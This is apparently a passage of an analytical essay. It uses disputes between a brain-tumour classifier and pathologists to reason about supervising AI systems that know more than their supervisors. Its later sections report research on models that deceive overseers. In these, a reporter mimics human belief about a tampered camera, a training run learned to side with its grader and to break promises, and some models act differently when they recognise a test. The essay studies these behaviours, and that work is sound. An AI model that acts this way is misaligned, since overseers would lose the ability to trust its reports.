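A confident answer can also be useless. In the eight Swedish cases that matched healthy or inflamed tissue, brain scans had shown a tumour, but only 15% to 50% of the cells in each sample were tumour cells. Schepke and colleagues called these results "non-contributory" and kept the pathologists' diagnoses.

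A confident tumour label on tissue that contains no tumour is more dangerous. Moosa, Alanany and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the accuracy of molecular classification of pediatric CNS tumors*, tested two classifiers on samples from children in Qatar, including ten brain lesions that were not tumours. A classifier from the US National Institutes of Health labelled three of these lesions low-grade glioma with a score above 0.9. The three were a malformed cluster of blood vessels, a lesion of the genetic disease tuberous sclerosis and a patch of abnormally formed brain. The Heidelberg classifier did not make these mistakes, but any classifier whose scores must add up to 1 could, because it has to divide all the probability among its classes even when the tissue is unfamiliar. Calibrating the scores on known tumours does not protect against this.

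By 2026 some researchers had begun to score pathologists against the classifier. *Diagnostic accuracy of neuropathological assessment across different diagnostic settings for high-grade gliomas* (Christoforou, Elmuradova and colleagues, 2026) used methylation class as the reference standard for 130 patients in Berlin. A general pathology department found 79% of the high-grade gliomas and a specialist department found all of them. The specialists' one "false positive" was a sample in which they saw a dividing cell and signs of growth, but which the classifier matched to tumour-free brain. The Swedish researchers treated the same kind of conflict as a failure of the test. Christoforou and colleagues advise caution about this case, but they still count it against the pathologists in their statistics, just as earlier researchers counted every dispute against the model.

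### Why pathologists accepted it, and why diabetes was different

Pathologists could check the classifier's answers independently. If it matched a tumour to a class known for a certain gene fusion, a laboratory could test for that fusion. This probably mattered more than the classifier's accuracy figures, because a model that only relabelled slides would have given pathologists no independent way to tell whether its labels or theirs were right.

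It also helped that the classifier could leave a tumour unclassified, which pathologists find hard to do when they are under pressure to name every one. The measurement was also repeatable. When two laboratories each processed the same 53 samples from the beginning, their results matched for 51, and the other two samples fell just below the cut-off in one laboratory. The website was free, so sceptics could try the classifier on their own difficult cases.

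Acceptance still left the diagnosis with pathologists. cIMPACT-NOW, an international group of specialists that advises on the classification between WHO editions, treats the methylation class as one layer of evidence alongside microscopy, scans and other tests. The group asks laboratories to report the classifier's version, the score and whether the tumour matched a methylation class, according to *Methylation profiling in neuropathological tumors diagnosis*. *Imaging diagnosis of adult-type diffuse gliomas in the era of WHO CNS5* lists a distinct clinical picture, as well as molecular clustering, among the group's proposed criteria for admitting new tumour types.

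A similar attempt to reclassify diabetes has had less success. In 2018 Emma Ahlqvist and colleagues used a computer to group 8,980 newly diagnosed Swedish adults by six measurements, including age, body mass index, blood sugar and resistance to insulin. They found five groups with different risks. The most insulin-resistant group, for example, was more likely to develop kidney disease. The groups reappeared in other populations.

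John Dennis and colleagues (2019) then used data from two large drug trials to show that the groups were no more useful than the measurements behind them. Age at diagnosis alone was about as good as the groups at predicting how quickly patients' blood sugar would worsen. A standard measure of kidney function predicted kidney disease better than the groups did, and a model using a few ordinary measurements was better at predicting which drug would work.

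The likely reason is that the measurements vary smoothly from person to person. Dividing a continuum into categories loses information, because it separates people who are nearly identical and groups them with others who are quite different. Many brain tumours do fall into distinct groups, because they grow from different cells or depend on different mutations, but this may not be true of all 184 subclasses. Someone should run Dennis and colleagues' comparison on any of the finer subclasses before doctors use it to choose a treatment.

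### Two ways to satisfy a regulator

A tool can reach patients without any change to the official categories, and regulators have accepted quite different evidence for this. In March 2025 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) issued its first favourable opinion on an AI tool for use in drug trials. The tool, AIM-NASH, scores biopsies for a liver disease in which fat leads to inflammation and scarring. Its developers trained it on more than 100,000 annotations by 59 pathologists. Trials usually rely on a consensus of three pathologists. The EMA concluded that the tool's reading, checked by one pathologist, was reliable and varied less than that consensus.

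A few months later the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised ArteraAI Prostate, which uses biopsy images to estimate the long-term risk that a man's prostate cancer will spread or kill him. Andre Esteva and colleagues (2022) had developed the approach using data from 5,654 men in five randomised trials, with a median follow-up of 11 years. In men whose data were not used for training, it predicted outcomes better than the standard risk groups, which depend partly on a pathologist's grade.

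| | AIM-NASH | ArteraAI Prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Judged against | Pathologists' consensus | Spread of cancer and death |
| If it disagrees with pathologists | Counts as an error | May count as an improvement |
| Main strength of the evidence | Quick to collect and suited to trials that already use biopsy scores | Concerns what happens to patients |
| Main gap | Cannot show that the scores predict liver failure | All the men had radiotherapy, so it cannot show who would be safe without treatment |

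The EMA's standard suits drug trials, which compare biopsies before and after treatment. A consistent measure is valuable for that comparison even if all its readings are slightly too high or too low.

### What to do for the patient in front of you

The WHO took about three years to act on the brain tumour classifier, and a patient with a disputed diagnosis usually cannot wait that long. The doctor needs to know only whether the disease is likely enough to justify treatment, not whether the model or the experts are right.

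Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set out the calculation in 1975. Let *p* be the probability that the patient has the disease, "benefit" the net good that treatment does to someone who has it, and "harm" the net damage to someone who does not, both on the same scale. Treatment is worthwhile on average if

*p* × benefit > (1 − *p*) × harm,

which rearranges to

*p* > harm / (harm + benefit).

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If treating a sick person does nine times as much good as treating a healthy person does harm, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%.

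In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, where the panel and the more accurate model made independent errors, 56% of the patients only the model flagged had the disease, compared with 18% of those only the panel flagged. Whether to act on either group depends on how probable the disease must be to justify acting.

| Harm : benefit | Threshold | Model only (56%) | Experts only (18%) |
|---|---|---|---|
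| 1 : 9 | 10% | Treat | Treat |
| 3 : 7 | 30% | Treat | Do not treat |
| 6 : 4 | 60% | Do not treat | Do not treat |

The doctor should treat both groups if the treatment is a safe and effective drug, and neither if it is a dangerous operation that helps only modestly. The disagreement matters only when the threshold for treatment is between 18% and 56%, and there the doctor should follow the model. A hospital that always follows its panel treats the "experts only" patients and leaves the "model only" patients untreated, which no threshold justifies.

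These percentages depend on how common the disease is. In a screening programme where 2% of people have it instead of 20%, the same model and panel would produce a "model only" group in which about 9% have the disease and an "experts only" group in which about 2% do. With a threshold of 10%, the doctor would now treat neither group. Calculating the percentages also requires knowing both sides' error rates. A hospital that doesn't know them can instead re-examine a random sample of its own disputed cases. If 28 of 50 "model only" patients turn out to have the disease, the true share is probably between 42% and 70%, which is precise enough to decide whether to treat at a threshold of 30% but not at 60%.

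Another test is often better than an immediate decision if its result could change that decision. With the stain described earlier, which colours 90% of tumours and 5% of benign tissue, a positive result raises a "model only" patient's probability from 56% to 96% and a negative one lowers it to 12%. At a treatment threshold of 30%, the result determines whether the doctor treats. At 10%, the doctor would treat either way, so the stain would only delay treatment. Drexler and colleagues similarly advise doctors to plan further treatment for glioblastoma early, rather than wait for the classifier, if the findings from surgery and under the microscope both suggest that diagnosis.

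"Disease" in the formula has to mean a condition that treatment improves. If a panel and a model both call a prostate tumour Grade Group 1 cancer, *p* is close to 100%, but surgery does so little good that the threshold for operating may be just as high.

The reasoning fits some real decisions. *The central nervous system tumor methylation classifier changes neuro-oncology practice* (Karimi, Zuccato and colleagues, 2019) describes a 20-year-old woman in Toronto whose brain tumour looked as if it might be high-grade. Her doctors planned radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The classifier then matched the tumour to a benign type with a score of 0.9, and two neuropathologists agreed after looking at the slides again. A score of 0.9 on its own leaves about a 10% chance of something else, not all of it dangerous, and radiation to a young brain can do lasting damage. The doctors chose regular scans instead,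 which would also give them a chance to act if they were wrong. She was well 13 months later, but that is too soon to prove the diagnosis.

She was one of seven patients in the study whose treatment changed, or would have changed if the result had come earlier. The study covered 55 difficult cases out of 1,670 operations, so such changes are uncommon. But a wrong diagnosis can have severe consequences. In *Prognostic significance of molecular subgroups in survival outcome for children with medulloblastoma*, profiling contradicted the diagnosis in seven of 48 Malaysian children. All seven had received treatment for medulloblastoma, and six died. Most of their actual tumours were also very aggressive, so the right treatment might not have saved them.

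### Deferring to the model, and overruling it

A doctor's agreement with a model is strong evidence only if the doctor would have reached the diagnosis without the model. In the 1,000-patient example, when the panel and the model independently diagnose the disease in a patient, they are right 99% of the time. If the panel just repeats the model's positive diagnoses, that figure falls to 89%, the same as for the model alone, even though the record still contains two opinions.

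Doctors do defer in this way. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

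Other doctors make the opposite mistake. In experiments by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023), radiologists gave an AI system's predictions too little weight, and on average the predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Telling all doctors to trust AI more, or to trust it less, would therefore help some and harm others. It would be better for doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the model's and, if the two differ, to look up how often the model has been right in disagreements of that kind.

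This works only while doctors can still make the diagnosis unaided. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish endoscopists who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. Before AI was introduced, they found a precancerous growth in 28% of patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22% of the patients they examined without it. The study was not randomised, and other changes could have contributed. But if using AI does erode doctors' skills, their opinions become a weaker check on the model as hospitals come to rely on the model more.

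Fear of being sued may also push doctors to defer to AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) told American adults about a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When an AI system had also missed the bleed, 50% sided with the patient, compared with 73% when the AI had found it and the radiologist had overruled the AI. For a missed lung cancer, the figures were 64% and 79%. In the bleed case, participants were more forgiving of the radiologist if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

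Following the model isn't always legally safe either. American courts generally ask whether a doctor provided the care that a competent colleague would have, which favours the established diagnosis. In another survey experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues (2021) found that mock jurors judged doctors partly on whether they gave standard care and partly on whether they followed the AI's advice. A doctor whose AI recommends unusual care can't do both. Both experiments used invented cases, and courts have decided few real ones.

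A change in the official category removes some of this conflict. Before 2021, a pathologist who ignored a methylation result could say that the WHO's definitions did not mention methylation. For the tumours that the WHO now defines partly by methylation, a pathologist who ignores the result departs from standard practice. Where the category has not changed, a doctor who overrules a model, or follows it against the experts, should record the probability and threshold behind the decision, so that a court could judge it by what the doctor knew at the time.

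## What this implies for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors

A doctor who decides whether to overrule a diagnostic model is supervising a system that may answer one narrow question more accurately than the doctor can. People who train general-purpose AI face the same problem on many questions. They may have to judge a physics calculation that few specialists could follow, or a program too long for anyone to read. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods of supervising AI systems when the supervisor cannot reliably judge their answers unaided.

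Many developers train these systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a separate model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and developers then train the main system to give answers that this model rates highly. Human approval, like expert consensus in diagnosis, supplies the labels for training and often the reference standard for testing.

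### Choosing by approval

In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the panel made 70 errors and a better model with independent errors made 34. The table adds a model that copies the panel exactly and a hypothetical one that is always right.

| Model | Agrees with the panel | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy of the panel | 100% | 93.0% |
| Better model, independent errors | 90.1% | 96.6% |
| Always right | 93.0% | 100% |

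The copy again scores higher on agreement than the better model, despite making twice as many errors. It also scores higher than the model that is always right.

The panel is right about 930 of the 1,000 patients, so any model that agrees with it about more than 930 must share some of its mistakes. A model that agrees with it about 970 shares at least 40. Rewarding agreement beyond 93% therefore means rewarding shared mistakes, but a supervisor who doesn't know how accurate the panel is can't identify that threshold.

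Training a model on human approval repeats this choice thousands of times, because each adjustment favours whatever people approved of. The model need not copy its supervisors' judgement exactly, as the experiments on weak-to-strong generalization showed. But the student models in those experiments gained little when predicting which chatbot reply a person would prefer, the task closest to human feedback.

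### What is true and what people would believe

A system can also contain better information than it reports. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there. People can't tell the faked video from one in which the diamond is safe, but the AI could hardly predict the faked video correctly without representing the tampering somewhere in its calculations.

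The developers could add a component, called a reporter, that uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They would train it on scenes simple enough for people to judge. Two different kinds of reporter could do equally well in that training. A "direct translator" finds the AI's own representation of the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people.

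If people mislabel even one training scene, the human simulator gets the better score because it reproduces the mistake. With perfect labels, the two would tie. The table's exact copy of the panel behaves like a human simulator. A pathology model might do the same with the tumour that looks like inflammation. Its internal numbers could distinguish the tumour from inflammation, but it would still return "benign" because pathologists give that label.

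Doctors would respond by adding another instrument, as the Swedish researchers did when they gave MRI scans to women whose mammograms looked clear. Christiano and colleagues think extra cameras are sensible but don't want to rely on them. A system that searches for plans with good-looking results may find plans that also look good on the new cameras. An MRI scan is more trustworthy in this respect because no system is searching for ways to make the breast look healthy.

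They also consider changing the training so that it favours the direct translator, and look for a way each change could fail:

- Developers could penalise complicated reporters, since a translator needs only a dictionary while a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the AI's model of the world is much larger than ours, the dictionary could become the more complicated of the two.
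- They could compare the reporter's answers across similar scenes. A human simulator would report tampering when a torn screen makes it visible and deny it in a nearly identical scene where the screen stays intact. But a more sophisticated simulator could learn to keep its false stories consistent.
- They could reward reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives the counterexample: a simulator could use that state as a source of random numbers and pick any story that fits the video.

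These counterexamples show that no one has a method that is guaranteed to work. The researchers looked for any plausible case in which a method fails, so we can't infer from the counterexamples how often that would happen.

*ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to translate between an AI's model of the world and a human's. Suppose a person thinks of a diamond as "in the vault" or "stolen", while the AI records what occupies each point in space. Translation is easy in that case because a person can check whether the diamond's coordinates lie inside the vault. It would be much harder if the AI used concepts people have no words for.

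The brain tumour classifier is a real but mild example of such a mismatch, since most of its classes did not match official types one-to-one. Pathologists could still build much of the dictionary because they could examine the tumours in each class and test them for mutations. Supervisors of a general AI system would need a similar way to examine what its concepts refer to, or a way to learn the concepts themselves, as the chess grandmasters did.

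### Models that side with their grader

A real training run has since produced evidence of a related problem. During reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's answers. As long as the grader rewards what users want, a model that does what users want behaves the same as one that does whatever the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to tell the two apart. They compare the problem to an X-ray model that learned to recognise the hospital instead of pneumonia. The grader's preferences can be a shortcut in the same way, because they predict reward in training but are not part of the task.

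The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy adopts the style that its documents said the grader prefers, the model is following the grader. The documents had to describe both parties' preferences because, in early trials, models trained on only one party's preference attributed it to the others too.

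Højmark and colleagues applied this test to four stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more in later stages than in earlier ones. The balance between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everything it read.

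They then replaced coding style with honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was already breaking its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so it hadn't learned to deceive from them. The experiment showed that it would mostly keep its word if it believed the grader was rewarding honesty. A supervisor who tested it in what looked like an honesty exam might see it break its promise only about 9% of the time and conclude that it was trustworthy.

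The evidence comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming exercises. On two of the four main coding tests, the increase was small or uncertain. Training on invented documents may also change a model in ways the researchers did not intend. However, a check on a model that other researchers had trained in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests supports their test. That model's average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

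### Debate between models

Researchers have proposed several ways to help people judge answers they could not produce themselves. One is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a less capable judge decides between them. This resembles sending a disputed biopsy to a reviewing pathologist, except that the pathologist can examine the slide without hearing either side, while the debate judge has to rely on the arguments. That makes the debate judge easier to mislead.

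Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate on people who knew little about the topics, all obscure developments in science and technology. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of an AI model, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (P = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one of the statements, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

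The improvement is encouraging but less impressive than it looks. Guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy, and the percentages imply only about 90 judges, so 57.6% could be luck. The people in the debate group also started almost nine points below 50%, so a debate that only made them unsure enough to guess would have raised their accuracy to 50%. The people with a single adviser started above 50%, so guessing would not have helped them. Groups did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8% to 65.3% when the researchers combined several people's answers by weighted voting.

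Debate improved one AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 84.9% to 90.4%, while another, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been chance. When several copies of similar AI judges discussed a case, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. Pathology panels that settle disagreements by discussion run the same risk.

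*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests why results vary so much. In the study, a strong model solved programming problems and visual puzzles, a second copy criticised its answers, and a weaker model judged whether each answer was correct. Adding the critic's argument to the first model's defence improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five model pairs and made no detectable difference in the other two. In one pair where the critic helped, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles by itself.

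The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but similar conditions apply to second opinions in diagnosis. Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A single independent critique may therefore be enough, at least for answers that a judge can test.

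Debate can also fail when developers use it for training, because models can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues describe recent work in which this happened when models were trained with a weaker AI judge, though the training also made them more accurate at mathematics. In another experiment they cite, training by debate led to less cheating than training with ordinary AI feedback.

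### Weak critics and small checks

A supervisor may be able to give useful advice even if they can't judge the final answer. A junior pathologist who can't classify a tumour can still ask whether anyone has looked at the edge of the slide. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried this with language models. A strong model answered a question, a weaker one criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it.

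On difficult science questions, the share of correct answers rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. On a test of following instructions, it rose from 61.6% to 72.1%. The comparison answers were not revised, so part of the gain may have come from having a second try. Poor criticism could also remove the benefit. With 16 attempts at each science question, the strong model found at least one right answer 83.8% of the time by itself, 90.4% with the weak model's criticisms and 83.3% with criticisms deliberately chosen to mislead it.

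Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model only on criticisms that led to a correct revised answer. They could identify these because they had an answer key. A supervisor facing a question that nobody can answer could not select criticisms this way. The method shows that weak advice can be valuable, but not how a supervisor could recognise good advice without already knowing the answer.

Checking small parts of an answer is more promising when each check has a known error rate, as a stain does. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) work out when a person with limited time can accept an AI's claim on this basis. If each check lets a false claim through at most half the time, however cleverly the AI responds, a false claim survives five checks at most 1 time in 32, or about 3%. More checks are not always better, because people sometimes reject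 true claims by mistake. A true claim that passes each check 95% of the time survives all five only 77% of the time.

This works well for claims that can be checked piece by piece. A person can check randomly chosen entries in a conference schedule for clashes, and a proof-checking program can verify each step of a mathematical proof. It is hard to think of a check with a known error rate for the claim that a policy is wise. Zhang and colleagues tested the general idea only with AI models playing both parts. Answers left unrevised after questioning were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not others.

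### Training on a model's own consistency

Developers can also leave human labels out altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a language model label its own training data by looking for a set of labels that fit together. The procedure starts with a few random labels. It repeatedly picks an example, asks the model which label best fits all the other labelled examples, and repairs any contradictions, such as two different answers to one sum both counted as correct. It keeps a change that raises the total score:

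score = α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. Sometimes it also keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck. The developers then train the model on the finished labels.

The principle resembles that of latent class analysis. On a test of common misconceptions, training on the model's own labels gave 90.9% accuracy, compared with 92.0% with correct labels. When the task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached about 80%, the same as with correct labels, while human annotators reached 60%. On this task the model did better without its supervisors' labels, and the researchers could prove it because the bloggers had stated their gender.

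The method also shares the main weakness of latent class analysis, which is that labels can be perfectly consistent with one another while all tracking the wrong thing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several methods of this family, including one related to Wen and colleagues' procedure that needs less compute. Performance fell when they added distracting features to mathematics problems, such as a character who agrees with one of the solutions. When the task was to judge whether political statements were true, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. No method reliably avoided these shortcuts, which are like those found in medical images.

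Wen and colleagues also built a task that their method was certain to fail. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model which of two poems was better. The model did no better than guessing, because internal consistency can't reveal a preference that only that person can state.

### Letting a model challenge the answer key

Physicists recently corrected their own answers after a model disagreed with them. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), experts supplied 50 unpublished research problems with answers that are easy to check and hard to guess. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In each of these cases, the model's answer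 was right.

Training on the original answer key would have pushed the model towards the experts' mistakes. The remedy was for physicists to redo the calculation. Because a calculation can be checked step by step, they did not have to trust the model's answer.

The procedure resembles discrepant resolution, because Chandra and colleagues describe re-examining the model's apparent errors but not a sample of the answers that matched the key. The resulting bias matters less here than in diagnosis, where two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question often match by chance. Most of the answers here were long decimals or strings of numbers, so unrelated mistakes would almost never produce the same answer. The model and an expert could still make the same mistake, for example if both used a faulty formula from a published paper, or if the expert had used AI to help solve the problem, as some did. Redoing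 a few of the matching calculations from scratch would show whether this happened.

### Where the comparison with medicine breaks down

Medicine has unusually good ways to settle disagreements, such as patients' outcomes and independent tests. Many judgements that people will want from AI can't be checked in comparable ways. A government that follows an AI's advice on avoiding a war will never see what would have happened otherwise, and it can't repeat the decision many times to measure an error rate.

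Some judgements lack an agreed standard even within a science. Chandra and colleagues observe that when they ask AI agents to suggest new physics problems, the agents focus on details that a physicist might find uninteresting. The agents' judgement may be poor, but physicists don't fully agree on what makes a problem interesting. Only the later usefulness of the problems could show who was right, and physicists may never work on problems they find dull.

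A tumour classifier also has no stake in whether pathologists believe it. It gives the same score for the same tissue whether or not anyone is testing it, so a hospital can measure its error rate once and expect it to hold for similar patients. A general AI agent may have been rewarded in training for winning approval, and one way to win approval is to be persuasive. Canavan and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on human feedback made models more convincing without making them more accurate. An agent can also behave differently when it recognises a test. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated it as a trap and chose the users' side because they expected evaluators to reward that.

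A persuasive AI system can also bias the expert judgments normally used to check it. Doctors may change their diagnosis after reading a model's output, but a laboratory stain will still turn the same colour. If the only evidence about an AI's answer is its own explanation, people's agreement with the answer doesn't confirm that it is correct.

On questions of value, human agreement may be part of what makes an answer right. Fleck's view that facts arise within communities is contentious when applied to cancer, because patients fall ill whatever pathologists think. It's much more plausible for questions such as what makes a division of work in a family fair. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar split among theories of oversight. In their own work, the person is a checker who may be wrong about a claim with a definite answer. In some formal analyses of debate, human judgements define the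 correct answer, and the procedure is designed only to use as few of them as possible.

Most practical questions combine facts and values. An AI might predict better than any surgeon whether a low-grade prostate tumour will spread, and outcomes could prove it. That would not show how much risk of incontinence a man should accept to get rid of the tumour. People can also reason badly about values, through ignorance or prejudice, so their first answers sometimes need correcting. The way to do that is to give them better information and arguments and see whether they change their minds, which again depends on the arguments being honest. An AI should at least distinguish questions of value from questions of fact. When Canavan and colleagues mixed political opinions with mathematics problems, methods that train without human labels often produced confident verdicts on the opinions too.

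### Keeping the consensus or overriding it

The best argument for keeping human consensus as the default is that any rule allowing an AI to override people when it is confident would also allow a mistaken or manipulative AI to do so. Disagreement alone can't show whether the AI is right. People also know something about their own habitual errors and have ways to catch them, such as courts and second opinions. Nobody has comparable experience with the errors of a new AI system.

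Defenders of the consensus still need evidence that it deserves to be the default. They could have independent checkers audit a random sample of answers, including ones on which people and the AI agree, and publish how often people were wrong. They could also show that people were usually right in past disputes that later evidence settled. If an audit finds that people are wrong in most disputes of a certain kind, as the physicists were with their answer key, keeping the consensus as the default in those disputes means knowingly choosing the less accurate answer.

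The case for overriding the consensus is that its errors harm people, such as patients whose cancer everyone overlooks. Training a model to match the consensus may also produce the human simulators that Christiano and colleagues warn about. How much evidence an override needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, and medicine's treatment threshold gives a rough guide. If wrongly following the AI would do as much harm as rightly following it would do good, an override needs only a better than 50% chance that the AI is right. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the chance must exceed 90%. Thirty randomly chosen disputes, all settled in the AI's favour by an independent test, would barely support that, because the AI's true error rate in disputes could still be about 10%. If the harm is 99 times the benefit, the supervisor would need about 300 such disputes with no failures. Nobody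 could collect that many for decisions that are both rare and irreversible.

These figures assume that the AI behaves the same way in disputes that nobody audits. A supervisor would have to support that assumption separately, by concealing which cases are audited, using tests whose results the AI cannot influence, and checking that its answers stay the same when it believes the grader wants a different answer. A record from one version of a system would also be weak evidence about the next version, since further training can change whom it sides with.

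When an AI and its supervisors disagree, developers can follow the human answer for now, record the AI's answer, and leave the case out of the training data until someone has settled who is right. This delays the correction if the AI was wrong, but if the AI was right, it avoids training the AI to give the answer people expected instead.
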